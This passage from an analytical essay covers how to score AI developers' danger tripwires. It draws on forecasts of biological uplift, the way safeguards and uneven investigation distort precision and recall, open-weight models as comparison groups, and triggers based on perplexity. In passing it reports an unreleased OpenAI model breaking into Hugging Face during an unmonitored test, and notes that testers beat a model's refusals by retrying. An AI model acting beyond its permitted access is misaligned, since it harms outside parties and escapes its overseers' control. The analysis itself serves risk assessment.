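| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups' medians were too high, and the virologists, who knew most about the tasks, did worst. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, though the order held in more than three-quarters of Parry and colleagues' resamplings.

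There is only slight evidence that forecasters who expected too much of the novices also overestimated the risk of an epidemic. The median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Among the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial best, the median was 0.18%.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The answers moved closer together, but the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

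Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters about hypothetical future trials, and the answers show roughly how much they expect harm to rise with uplift. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group, a fivefold uplift, the median forecast of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. The forecasters expect harm to grow more slowly than skill, as in Righetti's model. They did not expect a large uplift soon, and their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

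The survey also casts some doubt on the earlier study's 1.5% estimate. That estimate was for a world in which AI had matched the virologists, and o3 had done so before Parry and colleagues ran their survey. Yet the survey's median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier study's estimate with no scenario specified. The two panels differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but forecasters may find a test score more alarming when it is hypothetical than when a model has already achieved it and no epidemic has followed.

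### What quiet years can show

Take the 1.5% at face value for now, and suppose that an alarm is right about the capability. The chance of no such epidemic in the next five years is

0.985⁵ = 93%.

So 93% of correct alarms would not be followed by such harm within five years. If a scorer used a five-year window and accepted only epidemics of this size as confirmation, a perfect set of biological tripwires would have a precision of about 7%. Worthless alarms would have a precision of 1.5%, because at the baseline risk of 0.3% a year, a few would be followed by an epidemic by coincidence.

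Five years without an epidemic are only slightly more likely if the alarm is wrong. At the lower risk of 0.3% a year, the chance of five such years is 98.5%. Someone who at first thinks the two risks equally likely should still give the higher one a 48.5% probability after five quiet years.

How much quiet would it take to settle the matter? One common standard for strong evidence is that the observations be ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. For n harm-free years, that means

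(0.997 / 0.985)ⁿ = 10,

which gives n = 190 years. The table shows how the answer depends on the risk that follows a correct alarm.

| Annual risk after a correct alarm | Chance of five quiet years | Quiet years for ten-to-one evidence that the risk is 0.3% instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 97% | 573 |
| 1.5% | 93% | 190 |
| 5% | 77% | 48 |
| 15% | 44% | 14 |

The test would take 190 years because each year contributes so little evidence. Nobody could run it, since neither the models nor the defences against epidemics would stay the same for even 19 years.

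A few years without harm rule out only very high annual risks. With no harm in n years, the 95% upper limit on the annual probability of harm is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same formula that gave an upper limit on precision when no alarm had been confirmed. The limit is 63% after three years and 26% after ten, and it takes almost 200 years to fall to 1.5%. Nobody believes that the risk is 63% a year, but that is because of other evidence, such as how few people attempt such attacks, and three years without harm add almost nothing to that evidence.

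The longer record from before AI doesn't help much either, because it bears on the 0.3% baseline and not on the risk once a model has the capability. Even the baseline is uncertain, since investigators may never agree on what caused an outbreak. For example, Righetti lists the 1977 Russian flu as a potential laboratory accident, which would make it human-caused, like the epidemics both surveys were about.

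A year with an epidemic would be much stronger evidence than a year without one. An epidemic is five times as likely if the annual risk is 1.5% than if it is 0.3%, and it would take about 133 years without an epidemic to cancel the evidence from one. An epidemic still wouldn't prove the alarm right, because if AI adds its risk to the baseline, one in five epidemics at the 1.5% risk would have happened without AI.

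### Ten models in one year

A scorer might hope to gather evidence faster by counting each model separately. Suppose ten models cross the biological threshold in one year and three more years pass without an epidemic. Counting each model in each of those three years as a trial would seem to give 30 harm-free trials and lower the upper limit from 63% to 9.5%.

The calculation would be right only if each model brought its own separate chance of an epidemic. But the ten models largely share a pool of would-be attackers. In Righetti's risk model, an epidemic requires someone who wants to cause one, and such people are extremely rare. An attacker who already has one adequate model gains little from nine more, and if nobody tries that year, all ten models look harmless for the same reason. Attackers also face the same police and public-health systems whichever model they use.

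The forecasters were estimating the risk to the world once AI had the capability, however many models shared it. Multiplying that risk by ten would therefore be the same mistake in reverse. Ten independent 1.5% chances would give a 14% chance of an epidemic each year, which the forecasters never suggested.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much independent information a group of similar cases contains:

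effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between the cases, from zero for independent cases to one for identical ones. If ρ is 0.9, an invented but plausible figure, ten models are worth 1.1 independent ones. Three years of them amount to about 3.3 trials, and the upper limit falls only from 63% to 60%.

The models won't be perfectly correlated. One may have weaker safeguards, or its developer may publish the weights, so that it reaches people the other nine didn't. But most of the new risk then comes from that one model, so it still doesn't make sense to count ten.

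Counting models is more useful for the first base rate because testers can check every model for the capability without waiting for an attacker. But a flaw in a shared test may produce the same error ten times.

### Opinions, medians and smaller harms

All of this depends on figures that are only people's opinions. There is good reason to doubt them, and a critic may prefer a record of real events, however short. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists calibration against real outcomes as a key unresolved problem for estimates that language models make in place of experts. It also warns that human experts disagree enough to make even their estimates an uncertain baseline. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), researchers would prefer to calculate risk directly from a model's capabilities, but the connection is too complex, so they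 use structured rounds of expert judgement, with a range around each best guess to limit overconfidence.

There is also no simple way to correct the forecasters. They overestimated how well novices would do with AI and underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test, so it would be wrong to scale all their figures in the same direction.

However, the conclusion about quiet years doesn't require accurate forecasts. If the true risk is lower than the forecasters think, a quiet record is even less informative, as the 0.7% row shows. For 14 quiet years to be strong evidence against an alarm, the risk after a correct alarm would have to be about ten times the experts' median. So a critic who thinks the experts are exaggerating the risk can't also claim that a few years without an epidemic have proved them wrong.

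Medians raise a different problem, because they can hide most of the disagreement among forecasters. If five forecasters put the annual risk at 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, their median is 0.3% but their mean is about 1.3%, and nearly all of the mean comes from the last two. The median better describes a typical opinion, but someone deciding how much to spend on protection might reasonably care about the mean. Anyone who uses such forecasts should therefore give the quartiles and repeat the calculation with a low and a high estimate.

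Doing that with the quartiles from Parry and colleagues' survey puts the chance of an outbreak within five years between about 0.025% and 4.9%. The low and high estimates would justify very different policies. But five years without an outbreak would be only about 5% more likely under the low estimate than under the high one, so the record will not show which is right soon enough to be useful.

The most practical way to deal with this shortage of evidence is to score smaller harms, which happen more often. Suppose that some kind of AI-assisted break-in occurs twice a year, and that a correct alarm means the rate will double to four. Counting break-ins for three or four years would, on average, give ten-to-one evidence for the true rate. Forecasters can be checked on such events too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey with questions on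 smaller AI harms and cybercrime losses as well as catastrophes.

This works to the extent that the small harms come from the capability named in the tripwire. A rise in losses from fraudulent emails would be almost no evidence of whether a model can break into hardened systems, since fraudsters don't need that ability. In biology, even the smaller events are scarce. Righetti cites a database of 48 recorded attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon. Ten succeeded, and none of those led to an epidemic of the kind in the model.

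For rare harms, it is more productive to test the steps that lead to them. In Righetti's model, trials can measure how many novices succeed in the laboratory, and panels of judges can assess how well an AI model helps with planning. Learning the result of one eight-week trial lowered the forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. Someone who considers annual risks of 0.3% and 1.5% equally likely has an average estimate of 0.90%, and five years without an epidemic should lower it only to 0.88%.

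## When safeguards and uneven scrutiny change the score

The scores so far don't account for how the response to an alarm affects which harms occur and which are recorded. The developer adds safeguards, which may prevent the harms that would have proved the alarm right. Investigators also look harder at the model that set it off, so they trace more of the harms that remain.

### When prevention looks like error

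In the 40-model example, harm follows four of the ten alarms and also occurs with two of the 30 models that set off no alarm. Suppose safeguards prevent 80% of the harm after an alarm. On average, 0.8 of the four harms then occur, and the two harms without an alarm are unaffected. Measured precision drops from 40% to 8% and measured recall from 67% to 29%, although the same models set off alarms.

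| Harm prevented after alarms | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 67% | 18% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 22% |
| 80% | 8% | 29% | 25% |
| 90% | 4% | 17% | 26% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 26% |

Harm follows 6.7% of models without an alarm in every row, so once safeguards prevent more than about 83% of the harm that would follow an alarm, a model with an alarm looks safer than one without. A delay in confirming harm does not change recall if it is the same for all cases, but safeguards lower recall because they prevent harm only in models with an alarm.

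Hospitals have the same problem with software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. A doctor sees the warning and treats the patient, the patient recovers, and the record shows a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated this in a 2026 preprint, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using a model whose real accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured recall was off by about 40% of its true value and measured precision by about 65%. A true precision of 40% would then look like 14%.

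The share of silent cases that stay free of harm is the only score that stays the same in every row of the table, at 28 out of 30, or 93%. Ansari and colleagues show that this holds as long as the software affects treatment only through its alerts. For tripwires, it would not hold if a developer responded to one alarm by tightening the safeguards on all its models.

They also derive a correction for precision:

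true precision = measured precision + (harm rate without the tripwire − harm rate with it) / share of cases with an alarm

In the example this gives 8% + (15% − 7%) / 25% = 40%. However, nobody can observe the 15% once the safeguards are in place. A hospital can estimate it by comparing treated and untreated patients, provided that no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Ansari and colleagues accept that this condition is untestable. A tripwire scorer can't make even this comparison if developers keep their commitments, because every model with an alarm gets the safeguards, which leaves no untreated group.

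The scorer could instead assume what share of harm safeguards prevent and divide the measured precision by the share that gets through. But the result depends heavily on the assumption. A measured 8% implies a true precision of 27% if safeguards prevent 70% of the harm, 40% if they prevent 80%, and 80% if they prevent 90%. If none of the four harms gets through, which has a 41% chance of happening, the corrected precision is zero whatever share the scorer assumes.

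Safeguards can also distort comparisons between tripwires. Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, compared age and haemoglobin level as predictors of which patients at King's College Hospital in London would die within 24 hours. Age was a far stronger predictor than haemoglobin, which did no better than chance. They attribute this to treatment, since doctors can act on the causes of a low haemoglobin level but can't change a patient's age. The experiment was deliberately simple and doesn't rule out that haemoglobin is just a weak predictor over one day. Still, the same mechanism would affect a ranking of tripwires, where those with the least effective safeguards would tend to score highest.

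A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient whose predicted chance of survival is 9%. The hospital reserves a form of life support for patients above 10%, so this patient doesn't get it and dies, as predicted. An alarm could similarly cause harm if criminals learned from it which model was worth stealing. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* adds that a model whose predicted probabilities are accurate both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because using it has changed nothing. So if harm keeps following alarms as often as the developer said it would without safeguards, the safeguards are probably not working.

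### What forecasters expect safeguards to prevent

For biological risk, the available figures on how much safeguards would prevent are again opinions. The median expert whom Williams and colleagues surveyed put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. With two kinds of protection added, the estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline:

- Frontier models had to keep their weights private and have safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions.
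- Major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

The measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI had added, or 89%. They removed 68% of the total risk, which includes epidemics unrelated to AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the two measures together also brought the risk close to baseline in a milder scenario, in which AI had enabled 10% of non-experts.

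A scorer can't simply credit a tripwire with the 89%. That figure depends partly on a law about DNA companies, which AI developers have no power to enact, and on every frontier developer keeping its weights private. The estimate of prevented harm also depends on the estimate of harm without safeguards, and the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected AI to help laboratory novices much more than it did.

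If the forecasts are roughly right, though, waiting for epidemics is even less informative. It would take about 240 years without an epidemic to get ten-to-one evidence that the annual risk was 0.3% rather than 1.25%, and about 2,300 years to get equally strong evidence that it was 0.3% rather than 0.4%.

### Looking for a world without the safeguards

The direct way to learn what would have happened without an alert is to hide some of them. A hospital can do this for randomly chosen patients and see how they fare, though Ansari and colleagues point out that this may endanger patients once doctors rely on the alerts. The equivalent for AI would be to release a random selection of the most dangerous models without safeguards. Nobody should accept that, so only indirect methods remain.

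A developer that runs a model on its own servers can count the misuse it blocks, but that count doesn't show how much harm the safeguards prevented. Suppose a developer blocks 2,000 requests for help with serious attacks. If one in 100 came from someone who intended to attack, and one in 20 of those people would have succeeded, the safeguards prevented one expected attack. If only one in 1,000 came from such a person, they prevented 0.1. The count also rises when the developer makes its filter more sensitive. It leaves out people who never tried because they expected to fail, and it includes some who will have switched to another model. The developer also benefits from a large number, so it would help if outsiders followed up a random sample of the blocked requests.

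Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, come closer to a control group. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Refusal training is often easy to undo. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. So if an open-weight model reaches the capability that set off an alarm about a closed model, the harm from the open model suggests what the closed one might have caused without safeguards.

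The wait for such a model is short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index of capability. In AISI's cyber tests, the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more recent figure of six to seven months for cyber capability.

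| Measure | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

One comparison of this kind has already begun. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which test individual skills, the open-weight GLM-5.2 of June 2026 did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, the model that triggered OpenAI's High alarm in February. No open model tested by August matched GPT-6 Astra, which triggered the Critical alarm. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100% in OpenAI's tests. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target. If open models stay six to seven months behind, one comparable to Astra would arrive in March or April 2027.

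Even a close match would be imperfect. DeepSeek V4-Pro equalled Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's narrow tasks, but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Whether two models have "the same capability" therefore depends on the test. Defenders can also spend the intervening months using the closed models to find and fix weaknesses, so the open model may do less harm than the closed one would have done earlier. But it may attract more attackers because it is cheaper. AISI estimates that a long attack run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

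Small samples are also a problem, because even an apparently large effect can be due to chance. Suppose harm follows one of ten closed models with safeguards and four of ten matching open ones. If the safeguards did nothing and the five harms fell at random among the 20 models, the closed group would still have one harm or none 15% of the time.

The remaining method is to score the capability, because safeguards that block misuse don't change what the underlying model can do. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the two institutes tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. If the developer responds by training the dangerous knowledge out of the model, testers need the version that set off the alarm. Epoch AI showed that such a test can be practical when its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working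 attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. This is strong evidence that an attacker could do the same, but it doesn't show that anyone has. Scoring capability removes the distortion from safeguards, but it doesn't measure how much harm they prevented.

### What would count against "we prevented it"

A critic may object that a developer can now excuse any alarm. If harm follows, the alarm was right, and if no harm follows, the safeguards worked. This is a fair complaint about a developer that offers nothing else in support. But the claim that safeguards prevented a harm has consequences that outsiders can check, and some observations would count heavily against it:

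- Testers switch off the safeguards and the model still can't do what the tripwire describes.
- Attackers get round the safeguards for months, or steal the weights, and no harm follows.
- People use an open-weight model with the same capability throughout the window, and harm of that kind doesn't increase.
- The developer's records, checked by outsiders, show almost no attempts at misuse.

The first observation would refute the alarm. The others count against the prediction of harm but don't settle whether the model had the capability. An absence of attempts could mean that the safeguards deterred people. And when the harm is as rare as an epidemic, a quiet period with an open model is weak evidence, because most years are quiet anyway.

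A developer can make its claim easier to refute by stating in advance how much harm it expects the safeguards to prevent. Suppose it says that harm would have followed every one of its alarms and that safeguards stop 80% of it. Each alarm then has a 20% chance of being followed by harm. If the alarms are independent, 14 in a row would pass without harm only 4% of the time, and the developer would have to give up one of its two claims. If harm would have followed only 40% of the alarms without safeguards, it would take 36 harmless alarms in a row to reach a similar point. If the developer claims that its safeguards prevent all harm, a single harm would refute the claim, but no number of harmless alarms could.

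A list of installed safeguards also doesn't show that they worked. Logan Ellis and colleagues describe two randomised trials of pop-up alerts for patients with acute kidney injury. In both trials, the alerts changed what doctors did but patients did no better. At the non-teaching hospitals in one trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the group without alerts.

### Who gets investigated

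Extra scrutiny after an alarm usually makes a tripwire look better than it is. Suppose investigators trace 90% of the harms that follow an alarm but only 20% of those from models that raised no alarm. Leaving safeguards aside, they find 3.6 of the four harms after alarms and 0.4 of the two others. Measured recall is 3.6/4, or 90%, when the true figure is 67%, mostly because investigators find so few of the harms the tripwire missed. Measured precision is 36%, slightly below the true 40%.

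Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses the standard example, the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy to check for cancer only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they learn little about how many men below it have cancer. Researchers often overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

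Leaving out the cases that nobody investigated doesn't help. Suppose investigators examine nine of the ten models with alarms and six of the 30 silent ones, and find harms in proportion to the share of each group they examine. Among these 15 models, precision is correct at 40%, but recall is still 90%. The false-alarm rate is now 49% instead of 18%, because most of the harmless silent models have dropped out of its denominator. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern, with recall too high and too many apparent false alarms.

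Investigators may also use different methods on the two groups. In a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, researchers relied on seeing no signs of embolism during follow-up. The equivalent for tripwires is to conduct a forensic investigation after an alarm, but otherwise to rely on no harm being reported. If the weaker method misses harms, both recall and the false-alarm rate will look better than they are.

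Begg and Greenes published a widely used correction in 1983. It takes the share of harmful cases among those that investigators examined and applies it to the rest of the same group:

1. Of the nine models with alarms that investigators examined, 3.6 were harmful, or 40%. Applied to all ten, that gives four.
2. Of the six silent models examined, 0.4 were harmful, or 6.7%. Applied to all 30, that gives two.
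3. Recall is therefore 4/6, or 67%.

Dividing each group's traced harms by the chance of investigation gives the same answer, since 3.6/0.9 is four and 0.4/0.2 is two.

The correction assumes that, within each group, investigators were no more likely to examine a harmful model than a harmless one. That is unlikely for silent models, because people tend to investigate them only after something has gone wrong. If suspicion led investigators to both of the harmful models among the six silent ones they examined, the correction would estimate ten misses and 29% recall. When investigators respond to several signals, such as an alarm, a government test and a user's complaint, the scorer can apply the correction separately to each combination. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* does this for three screening tests. This approach works only if the scorer knows all the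 signals that influenced the investigators.

### Auditing silent models at random

A random audit makes that assumption unnecessary. The scorer selects models at random from the full list of silent ones, and investigators examine each selected model as thoroughly as they would after an alarm, searching its usage records for misuse and checking known attacks for signs of its involvement. If the scorer selects six of the 30 models, each has a one-in-five chance of selection, so each harmful model in the sample counts as five.

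The result is correct on average but may be far off in any one audit. With two harmful models among 30, a sample of six contains neither of them 63% of the time, and the scorer would conclude that recall is 100%. It contains exactly one of them 33% of the time, which implies five misses and a recall of 44%. No sample of six can give the true 67%. The scorer would have to audit 23 of the 30 to have at least a 95% chance of including at least one harmful model. As its title indicates, the PSA paper found correction methods inadequate when there are few false negatives (the medical term for misses).

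Silent models can have different chances of selection if the scorer knows each model's chance. If ten of the 30 came close to the trigger level, the scorer could audit all ten, each with a weight of one, and four chosen at random from the other 20, each with a weight of five. If both harmful models are among the ten, those 14 audits give the right recall.

Auditing models leaves a large gap because nobody has complete usage records for open-weight models that people run on their own computers. For these models, the scorer can draw a random sample of serious cyberattacks and have investigators check whether AI contributed to each one and, if so, which model. Uneven tracing can also distort comparisons between open and closed models. Suppose harm follows 40% of open models but only 8% of closed ones because of safeguards. If investigators trace 20% of the harms from open models and 90% of those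 from closed ones, the measured rates are 8% and about 7%, and the safeguards appear to have almost no effect.

The effects of prevention and uneven scrutiny on measured recall can also cancel out. In the 40-model example, safeguards that prevent 80% of the harm leave 0.8 harms after alarms, of which investigators trace 0.72. They also trace 0.4 of the two harms from silent models. Measured recall is therefore 0.72/1.12, or 64%, which is close to the true 67% only by accident. A scorer who ran a perfect audit but ignored the safeguards would revise it to 29%, which is further from the truth.

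## Where to set the trigger level

A developer has to choose a trigger level before it has much of a record to learn from. If the level is too low, the developer pays for safeguards on harmless models, and if it is too high, a dangerous model goes without them. OpenAI made something like the second mistake in July 2026, when, during a test, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because, by its chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

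### The triggers developers use

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all defined their main triggers in words, not test scores. They differ more in how they allow for error.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has the most explicit warning system. Its main tripwires are "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to open a path to severe harm. In April Google added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm. Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, meant to give warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level. They then plan safeguards or, if the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, may move the alert threshold.

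OpenAI, by contrast, has dropped its lower levels. Its first framework had four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical), and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the 2025 version keeps only High and Critical, the two that require specific action. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* says the lower levels did little in practice but helped people place a model on a scale of danger. They would also have let a scorer check OpenAI's judgement on several harmless crossings before a dangerous one.

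Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases its threshold on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one of the threat scenarios Meta has worked out in advance. Meta chooses its tests according to what the model can do, rather than using a fixed set. It gets its margin by testing models before adding safeguards, with tools that bring out as much ability as possible.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar trigger for biological and chemical weapons, which a model would cross if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them. Anthropic overhauled the policy in February 2026 and now relies heavily on published risk reports, so the last row of the table describes the old version.

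| Developer | What the trigger describes | Who decides | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | What the model can do | OpenAI, with an internal advisory group and oversight by a board committee | Acts when it cannot rule the capability out |
| Google | Abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards | Internal governance bodies | Alert threshold below the critical level |
| Meta | A substantial contribution to a threat scenario | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Tests with strong tools and no safeguards |
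| Anthropic (2025) | Significant help to people with basic training | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | New assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of other improvements |

A trigger's wording determines what evidence can confirm an alarm. Testers can check OpenAI's cyber trigger with a model and a set of targets. Meta's trigger requires evidence of uplift, which takes longer to get. Google's also requires a judgement about routes to harm, and the company acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

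All four companies make the decision internally. Google consults outside experts "as needed" and Meta "where appropriate". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states only that the advisory group "may" review its determinations.

These rules provide for reviews, but they don't commit the developer to a date for checking a trigger or to an observation that would show it was wrong. Meta reviews its framework at least once a year, and Google reviews its own periodically. A review can replace a trigger without anyone deciding whether the old one was right. The same is true when Google moves an alert threshold after an alarm. Moving the threshold may be sensible, but a scorer should still record a false alarm at the old level. Google does consider how often related harms have occurred when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. This adds some evidence from outcomes,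 although a low count may only mean that earlier safeguards worked.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a developer that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the developers had put a number on the risk they would tolerate. Without that number, outsiders can check whether a developer obeyed its trigger, but not whether the trigger is too high or too low. The scores predate Google's 2026 framework and Anthropic's overhaul of its own.

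Outside critics have found a similar gap in the measures that follow an alarm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the structure of the 2025 version but objects that its sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Even a well-chosen trigger is of little use if any safeguard is accepted as a sufficient response.

### Perplexity as a trigger

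OpenAI does not seem to have published its rewritten framework by the start of December, more than three months after Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the plan. Meanwhile, it has begun requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide thresholds on 30 November. To assess models against them, OpenAI wants developers to use perplexity, which it calls "our closest approximation of model IQ", along with other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. The proposal gives no number or date for that threshold.

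Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Testers usually report its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next. Lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the right continuation (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40%. Below 0.8, or 45%, OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

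The argument for such a trigger comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist. He thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other training techniques mainly harness it. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A limit on perplexity might cover a danger nobody has thought of, which a tripwire that names a capability can't. Developers could also state the limit's safety margin as a number.

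Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists Pachocki's own criticisms of perplexity. Developers test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. A score doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without improving its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects that small improvements near that limit will bring larger gains in intelligence, so a margin of 0.02 would give less protection there than it does now.

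Perplexity does not capture reasoning, which is a serious omission. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, and a perplexity trigger would have missed it. The commentary still describes the metric as useful and suggests starting with comparisons between models of the same family.

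Microsoft's AI chief also objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Infocom, a Greek news outlet citing TechCrunch, reports that the published scores come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them.

Setting the trigger level in terms of perplexity would make it easier to tell whether a model had reached it, but harder to tell whether the level was right, because a model can score 0.70 without anything dangerous following. To make the trigger possible to score, a developer would have to add a prediction, such as which abilities it expects testers to find at that perplexity and within how many months.

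### Why tests notice a crossing late

Weak tests can delay an alarm even when the trigger is in the right place. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. Models become more dangerous over time, and testers report the highest level of danger that they have detected. Once a model's real level has passed the trigger, the chance that the testers have noticed is

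P(noticed) = 1 − e^(−S)

where S is the sensitivity of the tests, added up over all the levels between the trigger and the model's real level. That distance is the overshoot.

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.2 at every level. The chance that testers have noticed the crossing is then 18% when the model is one level past the trigger, 63% at five levels and 95% at 15. A developer that wants to be 95% sure of an alarm before its models become dangerous should therefore set the trigger 15 levels below that point. If the tests were twice as sensitive, eight levels would be enough. Better tests can let the developer set the trigger higher, which avoids some false alarms.

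A margin measured in levels gives less time when progress speeds up. Fifteen levels last 15 months if models gain one level a month, and five months if they gain three. When progress is fast enough to make the margin inadequate, Google tests more often or adjusts its alert thresholds. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, measured its margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase and to design the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the tests worked, a model could grow fourfold just after passing one and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5.

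Bova and colleagues identify two main reasons why testing fails: competition between developers and uncertainty about how capabilities develop. Their model helps us reason about delays but doesn't measure them. Nobody has measured the sensitivity of real tests on such a scale, and the 0.2 is invented. The formula also has no term for a test that detects an ability the AI model lacks, so it can't show how many false alarms a lower trigger would cause.

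### Acting on a small probability

One way to choose a level is to compare the cost of safeguards with the harm they would prevent. Acting is worthwhile when

probability of the capability > cost of safeguards / harm averted if the capability is real

Meteorologists use the same rule to decide, for example, whether to salt a road when frost is possible.

In Righetti's model of biological attacks by small groups, the expected damage from a capable, unprotected AI is about $100 billion a year. If safeguards halve the damage, they avert $50 billion. Assuming they cost $1 billion a year, the developer should use them once the probability that the AI is capable exceeds 1/50, or 2%.

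That is a low threshold, and it affects when a test is useful. The test from the discussion of base rates, which goes off for 90% of models with the capability and 10% of those without it, can change the decision only if the probability before the test is between about 0.2% and 16%. Below that range, even an alarm won't raise the probability to 2%. Above it, the probability stays above 2% even if there is no alarm, so the developer should add safeguards whatever the test shows.

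The 2% threshold depends heavily on its inputs. If safeguards prevent a tenth of the damage instead of half, the threshold rises to 10%. If the damage is also ten times smaller, the safeguards at best save as much as they cost, so they are never worth adding. Both assumptions are reasonable, given how wide Righetti's own interval for the risk is.

The rule also counts harm to everyone, but the developer pays for the safeguards and mostly other people suffer the harm. A developer that expected to bear 1% of the damage would count only $500 million of averted harm. That is less than the safeguards cost, so the developer would not act however sure it was. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to have a say in the trigger level.

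### Weighing misses against false alarms

The cost rule needs a figure for the harm. Economists who predict financial crises often avoid this by asking only how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Alessi and Detken, in a 2011 study of warning signs for costly asset-price booms, use the loss function

L = θ × (share of harmful cases missed) + (1 − θ) × (false-alarm rate)

where θ, between zero and one, is the weight on misses. Someone who ignores the indicator can always raise an alarm, for a loss of 1 − θ, or never raise one, for a loss of θ. The indicator is useful only if its loss is lower than both.

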